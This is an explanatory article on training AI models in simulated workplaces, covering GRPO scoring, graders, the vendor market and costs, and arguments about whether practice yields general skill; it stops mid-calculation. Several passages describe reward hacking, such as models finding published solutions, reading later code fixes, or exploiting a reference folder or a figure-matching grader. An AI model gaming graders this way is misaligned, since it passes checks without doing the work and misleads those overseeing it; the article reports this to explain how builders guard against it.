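# Training AI on simulated jobs versus learning on the job

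## What a training environment is and what learning on the job would mean

A training environment, also called a reinforcement learning (RL) environment, is a simulated setting in which an AI model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. Language models were first trained this way on mathematics and coding problems. Since 2025 AI companies have been buying and building simulated workplaces, which imitate a whole job with copies of its software, invented documents, simulated colleagues and a supply of assignments. The model practises there before release, then does the real job using whatever it learned there.

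People gain much of their skill after they start a job, whereas an AI model trained on simulated jobs practices beforehand. A new accounts clerk already knows how to use a spreadsheet and what an invoice is, but spends months learning how this particular firm pays its bills. The dispute is whether enough practice beforehand lets an AI model skip those months or only delays them.

### Weights, pretraining and practice

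A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn input text into output. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that each weight controls how strongly one artificial neuron influences another, and that the weights start out random. In pretraining, the model works through an enormous amount of existing text, predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. Anything the model learns about bookkeeping, for example, is spread across the weights, with no separate file for any one fact.

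A pretrained model has read about many kinds of work but has not done any. Reinforcement learning gives it practice. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI gave a pretrained model problems in mathematics, coding and logic, and checked its results without showing it worked solutions. The model's score on the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps of 512 attempts each, or roughly 5.3 million attempts. A clerk could not make that many attempts at a job, but the method is practical for a model because computers can run thousands of attempts side by side and discard nearly all of them.

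### Environment, task and grader

Barber and Denain, who gathered answers from 18 people in the trade for the research institute Epoch AI, describe an environment as the actions a model can take and the surroundings that determine what those actions do. One of their examples is a working copy of Excel. A task is a single assignment in that environment. It consists of an instruction (build a pivot table of revenue by region from this raw data) and a grader, which here compares the finished table with a reference solution. One copy of Excel might hold hundreds of tasks. Some people in the trade use "environment" more loosely to mean a single task with its files.

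Graders vary more than environments do. According to NVIDIA's developer documentation, scores usually range from 0 to 1, and common graders compare the answer with an expected one, run tests on code, check the final state of the simulated software, or ask another model to judge the work.

Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) describes an open interface with a "reset" command that starts an attempt and a "step" command that submits one action and returns what the model can now see, a score, and whether the attempt is over. In the pivot table example, a reset would load a clean copy of the raw data, and each step would be a click or a formula. Resetting lets a thousand attempts begin from exactly the same place, which isn't possible in a real office.

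### Eight attempts at one spreadsheet task

Laboratories keep parts of their training methods to themselves, but DeepSeek-AI published the one it used, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and its central calculation fits on one line. The model attempts the same task several times. Its choice of tokens is partly random, so the attempts differ. Each attempt then gets an "advantage", a number for how much better or worse it did than the others:

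advantage = (score − mean score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model tries the pivot table eight times and succeeds twice. Successes score 1 and failures 0, so the mean is 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how far the scores spread around the mean, is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433. Each success gets (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, about +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, about −0.58.

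The mean is there because a raw score tells the algorithm little. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats it as an estimate of how well the model ordinarily does on that task, so that a positive advantage marks an attempt better than the model's own normal. The same formula with other numbers of successes shows what follows from this:

| Successes out of eight | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
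|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

A rare success changes the weights a lot, while a routine one barely changes them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes a proposal to drop the division by the standard deviation because it gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all the attempts agree. Dropping it would also weaken the signal from hard tasks that the model has only just begun to solve, where a single success in eight attempts would count for 0.875 instead of 2.65.

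The algorithm then changes the weights so that the tokens in the two successful attempts become more probable in that situation and the tokens in the six failures less probable. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If a successful attempt went through several wrong menus before reaching the right one, the tokens for those wrong turns get the same +1.73 as the tokens that created the pivot table, and it takes many more attempts to average that out. Each update is also small. With the usual setting, according to *DAPO* (2025), a paper on a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, an update stops raising the probability of a token that started at 1% once it reaches 1.2%.

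If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, the model learns nothing, because every score equals the mean and every advantage is therefore zero. (The formula strictly gives zero divided by zero. The standard fix, shown in *PearlVLA* (2026), a paper on robot control, is to add a millionth to the divisor.) *DAPO* discards these tasks and draws others until the batch is full. This was the last of several changes, and it raised the model's AIME score from 42 to 50.

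So this kind of reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does occasionally, and pretraining has to make the model capable enough to succeed by chance the first time. Several of the people who spoke to Barber and Denain wanted tasks that a model solves at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested dropping a task when the success rate reaches around 70%.

The calculation uses only the scores, which allows reward hacking, where a model gets a high score from the grader without doing what the task's author wanted. Suppose the pivot-table grader checks only the figures in the cells. A model that works out the totals and types them in gets full marks, and the next update makes it more likely to do this again. Barber and Denain heard of models that searched for a published solution, or opened later versions of a code repository in which somebody had already fixed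 the bug. DeepSeek-AI used fixed rules to grade reasoning problems because it had found that models learn to exploit graders that are themselves neural networks.

A grader can also give misleading scores when the model isn't exploiting it. The Agentic AI Foundation describes an exercise in which a model had to draw a pelican, and the automatic checks gave it credit for bicycle-like shapes even though it had not learned to draw the bird. An office has crude protection against both problems, because someone eventually looks at the work itself.

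### What a released model can still pick up

A language model's weights normally stop changing once it is released. Liu (2026) writes in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* that a language model "is trained once and frozen." If a user tells a frozen model that it has misread an invoice, it may apologise and correct the entry, but its weights stay the same. When conditions change, engineers collect new data and retrain the model, according to The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own*, which reports on a March 2026 paper by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik.

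Companies have practical reasons for this. New training tends to overwrite old knowledge, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) adds that facts stored in weights are hard to find, hard to delete and expensive to add. Notes stored outside the model have none of these drawbacks, and most deployed agents (models that carry out multi-step work with software tools) rely on them.

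A model with frozen weights can still adapt to material in its current input, which is called in-context learning. Given a firm's payment rules and three past invoices with the clerk's decisions, a good model will handle a fourth invoice in the same way. OpenAI's GPT-3 first showed this ability in 2020, according to Transformer, and by January 2026 several models could take in one to two million tokens at once. Gemini 1.5 Pro's limit of two million tokens was equivalent to about 25 novels. However, the model loses everything it learned in a session when the session ends.

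Saved notes get round that. The model, or the software around it, writes what it found out to a file or database, and the software puts the relevant notes back into the input next time. Chat assistants that seem to remember a user work this way. How much the notes help depends on how well the model uses them. *When Memories Get Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports that earlier models brought up notes in conversations where they were irrelevant, and that newer models do this less in the author's experience.

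In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent improved at its tasks while its weights stayed frozen. It stored verdicts on its finished work, along with people's corrections, in an external memory. Using Mistral Large, it succeeded on the first try 2.6 times as often as a version that could only look things up in a fixed set of documents. It also solved 22 of 84 tasks it had previously failed. The method does need someone to supply the verdicts and corrections.

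### Two meanings of learning on the job

Whether that agent learned on the job depends on how broadly the term is defined. Deployment-time learning is lasting improvement that a model gains from its own work after release. The wide sense includes saved notes, while the narrow sense covers only changes to the weights. Neither includes in-context learning that vanishes when the session ends.

Some writers use "learning on the job" only when a model's weights change, while others use it more broadly. *Memento-Skills* (2026) applies the term "deployment-time learning" to a system that builds up a library of written skills without changing its weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) defines the related term "continual learning" as competence that increases over time, regardless of the cause. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh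 Patel argues that models need to learn this way, by which he means updating their weights from deployment. Because the definitions differ, one person can say that AI systems already learn on the job and another that none of the usual ones do, and both can be right about the same product.

The distinction matters because weights and notes behave differently. *Always-On Agents* (2026) summarizes the tradeoff: knowledge in weights is quick to use but hard to inspect, and an edit leaves no record of what it overwrote. Notes take more work to consult each time, but people can read them and, at least in principle, undo them. Weight updates may have the advantage of building skill. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes practical systems that keep records that must last in outside stores and reserve weight updates for stable skills.

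Learning in the narrow sense exists so far mainly as research. Liu reports that a mid-sized open model, given access to its own weights and graded answers, edited those weights and became 6.6 percentage points more accurate on problems it had not seen. The result is early, and the feedback came from practice problems with known answers, which are very different from office work. A method from Google researchers comes closer to the ordinary meaning of "learning on the job". During a scheduled "sleep", the model moves what it picked up in use into its weights, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*.

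### The clerk's first day

Before starting the job, an accounts clerk can learn the spreadsheet program and how to check invoices in general. A model can also learn to check invoices in advance. *Environment Explainability*, the guide to a small training environment called InvoiceGuard, lists 22 tasks in which a model compares an invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record, looks for duplicates and reads the policy rules before it proposes a decision. Some of the invoices have the wrong price, and others look suspicious but are fine.

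Training is useful only if it transfers, meaning that it improves performance on tasks or in workplaces that were not in the training set. A clerk who trained on one accounting program and can then manage with another has shown some transfer.

A new employee can learn some things only on the job. The company's written policy is to pay suppliers after thirty days, but it pays one haulier immediately because the owner promised him that years ago. Her manager wants all queries in a single email on Thursdays and gets annoyed by phone calls. A simulated workplace can include an invented haulier and an invented manager, but memorising their habits would not help a model in a real job. The most it could usefully learn from them is to look for such exceptions, ask about them and write down the answers.

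That habit would be useful. The Agentic AI Foundation reports results from a simulated calendar built by Turing, a company that sells training data and environments. Agents completed about 90% of tasks when the instructions named the exact calendar, but only about 40% when they described it in ordinary language, because the agents then had to work out details for themselves. Practice could plausibly close much of that gap, since the answer was somewhere in the system, but the haulier's arrangement may be known only to the owner.

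One such exception hardly matters, but a firm has hundreds, and the next firm has different ones. The same is true of law offices and warehouses. These exceptions are part of the long tail, the many kinds of task that are each rare but together make up much of real work. The dispute is about whether simulated work can cover the long tail, either by including enough of it or by producing a model general enough to handle the rest with its context and notes. The alternative is that each round of practice only postpones the need to learn at work, so that the model starts better prepared but still has to learn what a clerk learns in the first months.

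## How simulated workplaces are built, sold and priced

Turing, which also made the simulated calendar, created a fictional pillow manufacturer called Cirrus Sleep for AI agents to practise office work in. WOWO, an Indiana radio station, summarised a report about it from *The Atlantic*. The firm's imaginary employees have jobs, salaries and personal lives, and they often burn out and rarely take time off. Such simulated companies also contain financial records, performance reviews, internal emails, disputes between colleagues and office gossip.

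Laboratories publish little about how they obtain simulated workplaces, so most of what outsiders know comes from people who sell or study them. For their Epoch AI article in early 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people, nine by call and nine in writing. The interviewees worked at environment start-ups, the largest laboratories and "neolabs", newer model developers such as Cursor. Some had environments to sell, so their forecasts of demand may be inflated. Their complaints about quality are more credible because they reflect badly on their own trade. Kourabi and Patel (2026) cover the same market in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, and present several of their claims about what laboratories buy as beliefs.

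### From code to office work

Mathematics and coding came first because both are easy to grade. A mathematics problem with a known answer needs no simulated environment. A coding task needs more, but most of the parts are already on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code.

Kourabi and Patel describe how a project called SWE-rebench collects these parts automatically. It starts from about 450,000 proposed changes to public code and keeps those that resolved a clearly described problem and came with new or altered tests. A language model then reads each project's files and writes instructions for installing it. Finally, the software runs the tests with and without the change, and keeps the task only if at least one test fails before the change and every test that failed passes after it. This leaves 21,336 tasks, under 5% of the starting number, but nobody had to write an instruction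 or a grader for this purpose. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. Another project, SWE-smith, makes more tasks by adding bugs to working code.

Office records don't come in that form. A payroll clerk's files may show what she paid a departing colleague, but they contain no test that fails when the amount is wrong. Even so, Barber and Denain found that office work had become one of the main areas of growth. Their interviewees mentioned tasks such as filing expense reports, making slides from a brief and updating customer records. One founder expected this kind of work to "explode this year", because labs want work that is valuable and measurable. Another interviewee thought mathematics might be shrinking as an area.

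Coding environments are still in heavy demand. Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers have acquired defunct start-ups just to turn their private code into environments. Coding environments have also started to look more like workplaces. A founder told Barber and Denain that in older ones the model only had to make failing tests pass, while newer ones give it GitHub, a code editor and Linear, which teams use to track their assignments.

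### Copying the software and inventing the records

Suppose that Dana, who works in Cirrus Sleep's warehouse, is leaving on Friday. The model has to work out what the company owes her for unused holiday and email her the amount. (Dana and her task are an illustration, but the steps for building such a task are the ones that people in the trade describe.)

The builders first need working versions of the personnel system that holds Dana's holiday balance, the payroll program that holds her salary and the email that contains her manager's promises. Start-ups often hire overseas developers to rebuild the screens of a real product, according to Kourabi and Patel. The vendor needs a copy it can reset for training, and some companies also block agents from the real product. Amazon, for example, has blocked most AI agents from its site and sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping tool.

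Another method is to wrap existing software. HUD, which makes tools for this, puts a program such as a browser or a spreadsheet into a container, a sealed package that runs the same way on any machine. A layer on top gives the agent a list of actions, such as clicking at a certain point or typing text. When the agent picks one, the layer carries it out in the program and returns the result. It also records every step, which helps with debugging and gives the laboratory material for later training.

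Copies vary a lot in quality. One laboratory researcher complained to Barber and Denain that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website which isn't useful". Vibe coding means letting an AI model write a program with little checking. If a copied personnel system fails to update Dana's balance after an approved request, a model that practises there may learn to work around a fault that the real system doesn't have.

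Once the programs work, builders can combine them. In Kourabi and Patel's example, the model is halfway through a coding task when a request for a change arrives on Slack, an office chat program. At Cirrus Sleep, Dana's manager could write mid-task that she is now leaving on Wednesday.

The records come next. Suppose Dana earns $62,400 a year, or $240 a day over 260 working days. The correct answer is $3,840 for 16 unused days, but the personnel system shows only 11, which gives the obvious but wrong answer of $2,640. In March her manager agreed by email that she could carry over five days from the year before, and nobody entered them in the system.

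That email makes the task difficult only if it is one among many, so the gossip and disputes are useful. The same goes for legal work. WOWO describes a simulated wrongful-death case against an assisted-living facility, with more than 100 invented documents, including Medicaid records, internal correspondence and a death certificate.

The records also have to agree with each other. If someone writing another task later gives Dana two days off in June, her leave balance and emails have to change too, or the reference answer to the first task becomes wrong. Someone therefore has to keep the records consistent when hundreds of tasks share one company history, which isn't necessary for a single spreadsheet exercise with no history.

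### Writing the task and the grader

An engineer can copy a payroll program without knowing how final pay works, so someone who has done the job has to supply that knowledge. Kourabi and Patel report that contractors from each profession design the tasks, write the expected solutions and specify how to score them, usually on contracts of at least three months. The people working on simulated companies include former lawyers, investment bankers and management consultants, according to WOWO.

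Task writers don't need to know much about machine learning. A founder told Barber and Denain that it matters more to know the field a task covers and to be good at writing instructions for models. Task writers also need a sense of what current models find hard, and one researcher thought a very heavy user of an AI coding tool might judge this better than an AI researcher. Another wanted the tasks in a set to draw on the same skills. Dana's task would then fit well with one about an unpaid invoice, since both require finding the deciding fact in somebody's email.

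A short program can check whether the model arrived at $3,840, but the email to Dana is harder to score. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them"), a 2026 feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains that a model can improve at programming by trial and error because code either runs or it doesn't, but no objective test shows whether a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy is good. AI companies have responded by paying professionals billions of dollars in total to write down in detail what good work contains.

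The result is a marking scheme, called a rubric. A rubric for Dana's email might give one point each for stating the right amount, explaining the five extra days and leaving out other people's pay. A second model then reads the email and awards the points. People still write most rubrics. Kourabi and Patel mention a start-up, the LLM Data Company, that is trying to have models write them, and they expect this to work better as models improve.

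A marking scheme covers only what its author thought to include, so two emails could each earn three points even though one would upset Dana. Even automatic tests for code have this problem. A researcher told Barber and Denain that several solutions may pass, though some involve better engineering decisions than others.

### Testing a task before anyone trains on it

A task that no model completes could be very hard, or it could be broken, perhaps because the March email was left out of the finished mailbox. The failed attempts look much alike in both cases, so a second professional tries the task without seeing the solution, which the trade calls a blind solve. If she also gets $3,840, the task is sound. If she gets $2,640, the task's author has to find out whether she missed the email or couldn't have found it.

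The builders then adjust the difficulty. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted models to succeed in at least 2% to 3% of attempts, because a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. At a 2% success rate, only about 15% of groups of eight attempts include a success. That share rises to 73% for groups of 64 and 92% for groups of 128. Harder tasks therefore need more computing for each group the model can learn from.

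An author can make a task easier or harder just by moving a clue. Dana's task would be easier if the instruction mentioned that her manager approved something in March, and harder if the approval were in a chat instead of the email. Laboratories want tasks of varying difficulty. One interviewee described a mixture in which models solve some tasks 30% of the time, some 5% and some never. After training for a while, models start to solve some of the tasks they had never solved.

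Last, the author looks for reward hacking. Suppose the grader searches Dana's email for "3,840". A model could pass by writing an email that mentions both possible figures, without working out which is right, so the author changes the grader to accept only one figure. A model might then find the reference solution in a folder that someone forgot to remove, or add five days to the personnel system without finding any approval for them. After each discovery, the author fixes the problem and has models attempt the task again.

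Interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality more consistently than anything else, even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year. One neolab researcher called this resistance the minimum a buyer should expect, and one founder said that checking for it takes "many many iterations". A bad grader spoils training and may also teach models habits that are dangerous outside the simulation.

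### Contractors and quality control

Much of this labour comes through Mercor, a company that three 19-year-olds founded in 2023 to match engineers with employers. AI developers kept asking it for experts who could produce training data, so it switched to supplying them. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that Mercor hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025 and reached a valuation of $10 billion. In August 2026, The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* reported that Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each.

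Hourly pay depends on the profession. Mint found a video editor earning up to $45, poets earning up to $150 and a dermatologist's job paying up to $250. The video editor captioned clips and rated model-generated videos, so a good part of Mercor's work has nothing to do with simulated offices.

凤凰网 follows a woman it calls Katya, who had moved from journalism to content marketing and then lost her work to AI. Mercor put her on a project where hundreds of people wrote questions a user might ask a chatbot, each with an ideal answer and a detailed list of what made it ideal. Each set took several hours to write and then went to other workers for review. Her managers called the customer only "the client". The project stopped two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was cancelled. Katya was writing for a chatbot rather than a simulated company, but she had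 to produce the same three things Dana's task needs: an instruction, a solution and a way of marking it.

One founder told Barber and Denain that people like Katya aren't hard to find, and that the main bottleneck is managing them and checking their work. Another said their company could earn more if it could produce more tasks that met customers' standards. A neolab researcher was particularly worried about contractors who let a language model do the work.

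Mercor requires contractors to install time-tracking software, partly to stop them using AI, and a spokeswoman told Mint that it had caught some of them doing so. In September 2026, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that several of OpenAI’s thousands of contractors had lost their jobs for using AI.

A contractor who has a model solve the task is paid an expert's rate for a machine's answer, and can also make the grading wrong. If the model misses the email in Dana's task, the incorrect sum of $2,640 becomes the reference solution, and the grader will mark every correct answer wrong. A careful person who solved the task without seeing the reference solution would catch the error, but a second contractor using the same chatbot would confirm it.

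### What it all costs

Prices vary widely, and most of the public figures come from a few people in the trade. These are the ones that Barber and Denain and Kourabi and Patel give:

| What the laboratory pays for | Usual price |
|---|---|
| Simple copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
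| Computing used to train on one task | about $2,400 |
| Exclusive rights | four to five times the non-exclusive price |

The $300,000 figure comes from a single interviewee, but it is consistent with a claim by andersonbcdefg, a sceptical newsletter writer, that laboratories regularly pay hundreds of thousands of dollars, and sometimes millions, for copies of products such as Linear and Salesforce. Several interviewees agreed on the price range for tasks. The rare $20,000 tasks involve especially complex software engineering. The computing figure is an estimate from Mechanize, which sells coding environments and so benefits if customers think that cheap tasks waste expensive computing.

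The price of a task looks reasonable compared with what the people who write it are paid. Four hours of an expert's time costs $180 at $45 an hour and $1,000 at $250 an hour. The price must also cover the marking scheme, the blind solve, the search for reward hacking and the vendor's profit.

Suppose a company like Cirrus Sleep uses one faithful copy of a complex product, three simple copies and 500 tasks at $1,000 each. The software costs $360,000 and the tasks cost $500,000, for a total of $860,000. By Mechanize's estimate, training on all 500 tasks would cost another $1.2 million in computing. If the laboratory wanted exclusive use of the package, the $860,000 would rise to between $3.4 million and $4.3 million.

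Doubling the number of tasks would add $500,000 but might require no new software. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI bought hundreds of website copies for ChatGPT Agent, its tool for operating a browser, and that laboratories pay for such copies once and reuse them for later models. At $20,000 each, 300 copies would cost $6 million. These figures don't show how many users it takes to earn such sums back, or how long a copy stays close enough to the real product to be useful.

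Exclusive rights cost more because a vendor that sells to only one laboratory gives up its sales to the others. If four or five laboratories would have bought the same environment, a price four or five times as high makes up for the lost sales.

One neolab researcher had seen contracts worth $300,000 to $500,000, while a founder said contracts often reached seven figures per quarter. At $1,000 a task, $1 million buys 1,000 tasks if the software already exists.

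### Sellers and buyers

Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 start-ups selling environments in January 2026. Almost all were early-stage, with fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. Some make copies of websites, while others, such as Mechanize, focus on software engineering. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* that Plato, a San Francisco start-up that builds simulated jobs, raised $16 million in October 2026. Nava Ventures led the round, and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, took part.

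These start-ups compete with older and larger firms, such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, that used to sell mainly human-labelled data and now offer environments too. One founder told Barber and Denain that the larger firms' advantage is that "they have the guys". A laboratory that suddenly wants 2,000 accounting tasks can get them from Mercor faster than it could recruit the accountants. Kourabi and Patel put Surge's annual revenue at close to $1 billion, though that covers everything Surge sells.

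Software companies know how their own products behave in unusual cases, and neither group can easily match that knowledge. Barber and Denain point to partnerships between Anthropic and Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and between OpenAI and the commerce companies Shopify and Stripe. They think the partners probably often help create environments or tasks, but the terms are not public. Google already owns Gmail, Docs and Sheets, so it doesn't need to copy them. It has also limited how fast outsiders can collect data from products such as Gmail, which makes them harder to copy.

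The main buyers purchase environments in different ways. According to Kourabi and Patel, Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies and has often been a new vendor's first customer. They suspect that it wants many competing suppliers to bring prices down. Managing so many vendors takes work, and Kourabi and Patel believe this is why Anthropic now makes them follow set technical formats. OpenAI uses fewer suppliers but spends more on training data overall. At Google, individual research teams decide what to buy.

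Buyers use environments for reinforcement learning and for benchmarks, which only measure a model. An employee of one vendor estimated that requests for reinforcement learning outnumbered requests for benchmarks by ten or twenty to one. Laboratories can also record a successful attempt and train a model to imitate it. This needs just one good example and works even where nobody can write a reliable grader. A founder said that laboratories behind the leaders tend to prefer imitation because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up. Vendors often don't know which use a customer has in mind.

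Chinese laboratories also buy environments. Kourabi and Patel think that Surge sells to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that access to environments substantially improved those companies' models. Chinese investors are trying to set up cheaper domestic suppliers.

Neolabs such as Cursor, whose main product is a code editor, can also build tasks from what their users do. These tasks start from real work, but the model still practises on them separately, and the improvement appears in a later version.

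### The reported billion dollars

In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, according to Barber and Denain. Four months later, Wing VC estimated in *RL Environments for Agentic AI* (2026) that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year with vendors of coding and computer-use environments. Wing expected laboratories' spending to grow three to five times into 2026.

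Wing is a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups, and most environment vendors are start-ups, so it would benefit from a large estimate. Yet its estimate is far smaller than the one in The Information. If "tens of millions" means $50 million, growth of three to five times gives $150 million to $250 million. Even $90 million growing fivefold comes to $450 million.

The two figures measure different things. One is a sum that people at Anthropic discussed spending, which the company may not spend. The other is an outsider's estimate of payments to two kinds of vendor, and it may exclude environments for law or finance, fees to contractors and the salaries of Anthropic's own builders. Contractor fees could be a large omission. If Mercor paid its contractors $4 million every day, they would receive about $1.5 billion a year, more than the sum Anthropic discussed. That money comes from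 several customers and pays for much besides environments, but some of it buys the tasks and marking schemes that go into them.

Anthropic's stock market listing documents from October 2026 show that it could afford the larger figure, a billion dollars a year. In 2025 it had revenue of $4.59 billion and an operating loss of $8.06 billion, according to CNA's *Anthropic's IPO*, so a billion dollars would have been more than a fifth of its revenue. In the first half of 2026, its revenue was $16.29 billion. At that pace, a billion dollars a year is about 3% of revenue.

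Computing costs far more than environments. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts the company's computing bill at $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026 and estimates that at least $5.93 billion of it went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. At that rate, a billion dollars for environments would equal at most about 8% of a year's spending on computing for those uses. Barber and Denain made a similar comparison for OpenAI, whose research computing for 2026 they put at a projected $19 billion.

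These sources don't show what Anthropic spends on environments now. The reported billion was a plan under discussion, Wing's figure is an estimate that is now many months old, and the totals from the filing are for computing. Spending in the hundreds of millions would be consistent with Wing's forecast. Anthropic could afford the full billion, but that is weak evidence that it spent that much.

### Whether laboratories will build their own

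Vendors may not keep receiving such large sums. andersonbcdefg argues that nobody should expect to build a lasting company on environments, because an environment is valuable only while models lack the skill it teaches. Once models have the skill, they can produce cheap practice material themselves, and the original environment becomes worth almost nothing. The writer compares vendors to the low-paid workers who labelled text for AI companies until studies in 2023 began to show that language models were better at some of the same jobs.

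A vendor can respond by making something harder, but the easy products, such as copies of DoorDash, Amazon and Linear, already exist. andersonbcdefg expects that vendors will eventually need something like a realistic heart-surgery simulator. Competition will also grow, since unemployed programmers can build environments with AI coding tools. Prime Intellect already runs an online collection of free environments, so a paid one has to be clearly better.

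Laboratories that do the work themselves avoid the vendor's profit margin and keep their training plans secret, and for tasks in AI research they already have the experts. One founder told Barber and Denain that there had been "substantially more in-housing" recently. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI is building its own human data team to depend less on Surge, Mercor and Handshake. xAI has hired its own "AI tutors" since it started.

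Companies that sell training data can lose customers quickly. Scale AI had more than $1.4 billion in revenue from these sales in 2024, according to Kourabi and Patel. Then Meta absorbed most of the company, and several other laboratories largely stopped buying from it because they didn't want Meta to see what data they were asking for.

The argument for vendors is that copying software is slow, routine work, which is why laboratories started paying others to do it. Wing adds that environments need constant renewal as models improve and learn to exploit the graders, so a good supplier would always have something new to sell. This is plausible, though Wing, as an investor in start-ups, has reason to hope it is true. The need for renewal would help firms that can keep producing good tasks more than those with one clever copy of a website. andersonbcdefg, arguing against vendors, reaches a similar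 view and considers supplying experts the only business in this market that might last, although a hard and unstable one.

Whether Turing or a laboratory owns Cirrus Sleep makes little difference for the models. By building in-house, a laboratory would avoid paying a vendor's margin and perhaps avoid some duplicated effort, but it would still have to pay somebody who knows payroll to think of Dana's five days and somebody else to check that a person can find them.

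## The case that practice on many simulated jobs produces general skill

Somebody had to invent the payroll task with Dana's five missing days, and a model that learns to find them has learned to solve one payroll problem. A large supply of such tasks might still make learning at work unnecessary, in either of two ways. The coverage claim is that laboratories can keep adding simulated jobs until models have practised most of the work that employers pay for. The generality claim is that laboratories can stop long before that, because a model that has practised enough different jobs will manage ones it has never seen.

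People often confuse the generality claim with the coverage claim, since both are reasons to buy more environments. But if a model that practised payroll fails at customs paperwork, that counts against only the generality claim. Someone who believes the coverage claim would just add customs paperwork to the jobs to simulate.

### Training jobs one at a time

Patel's *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, a May 2025 interview with two Anthropic researchers, contains the plainest statement of the coverage claim. Sholto Douglas works on scaling up reinforcement learning, and Trenton Bricken studies what happens inside models. Bricken expected that if AI progress stalled completely, AI would still take over white-collar tasks within five years, "even if you need to hand spoon every single task to the model." Douglas agreed that current algorithms would be enough, given enough of the right data, and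 that the expense would be trivial next to the salaries involved. This was their worst case, since neither expected progress to stall.

Mechanize's launch announcement, which thezvi quotes in *You Better Mechanize*, puts total salaries at about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. The example company with 500 tasks cost roughly $2 million, including computing. A hundred such companies for each of a thousand occupations would cost about $200 billion, or a little over 1% of one year's American wages.

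That calculation only works if practising payroll at a hundred invented firms prepares a model for payroll at a real one. If every employer needed its own $2 million simulation, recovering the cost by replacing a clerk who earns $60,000 would take over thirty years. So even the coverage claim requires skills to transfer, at least between employers within the same job.

Patel asked whether laboratories would have to build a special environment for every skill, which might mean "a decade of grinding." Douglas thought this was a question of efficiency. A laboratory can pay people to break a job into steps and grade each one, or it can spend more on computing and let the model learn by trial and error from a reward at the end. The second option becomes more practical as the model gets better at the ordinary steps. If a laboratory could pretrain a model on recordings of "every screen in America",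 he said, it could then set very different tasks, with rewards for results such as a website that stays up and that people like. His "right data" therefore includes much more than hand-written tasks.

Bricken added that people, like models, need to be shown how to do a task. Someone opening Photoshop for the first time will probably look for a video of another person using it. Patel answered that models surely already get that much data on every task. Douglas conceded there was no evidence that models learn from as few examples as people do.

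Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* responds to the objection that today's algorithms would need millions of recorded attempts at every job, which could take decades to collect. It argues that AI systems will first do AI research and find an algorithm that learns from as few examples as a person needs. This might well lead to automation, but the paper abandons the coverage claim, because Douglas argued that nobody would need a better algorithm.

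Vendors make a similar claim about coverage. In July 2026, Mercor bought Deeptune, which makes simulated software. The blog post announcing the deal claimed that a model can now learn almost any task "that can be clearly defined and scored", SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. That condition matters a lot, because it covers working out how much Dana is owed but not judging whether the email will upset her.

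### Mechanize's comparison with GPT-3

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, make the generality claim on behalf of Mechanize, which sells training environments. Before GPT-3, developers pretrained a language model on general text and then fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on a small set of specialised examples for each task. GPT-3 often beat the fine-tuned models through in-context learning alone. In June 2025 Barnett and colleagues thought that reinforcement learning was still at the earlier stage, with models trained on narrow tasks and unreliable outside them. They proposed training models across thousands of varied environments, and expected those models to adapt quickly to entirely new tasks.

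They estimated how much practice this would take. DeepSeek-R1 trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, a person would need 50,000 hours, or about six years without sleep (25 years at 2,000 working hours a year). The reinforcement learning used about 6 × 10²³ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps by which the trade measures computing. Matching what laboratories spend on pretraining would take about 6 × 10²⁶, a thousand times more. If a future run repeats each task as often as DeepSeek did, it will need a thousand times as much material:

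6 years × 1,000 = about 6,000 years of human work

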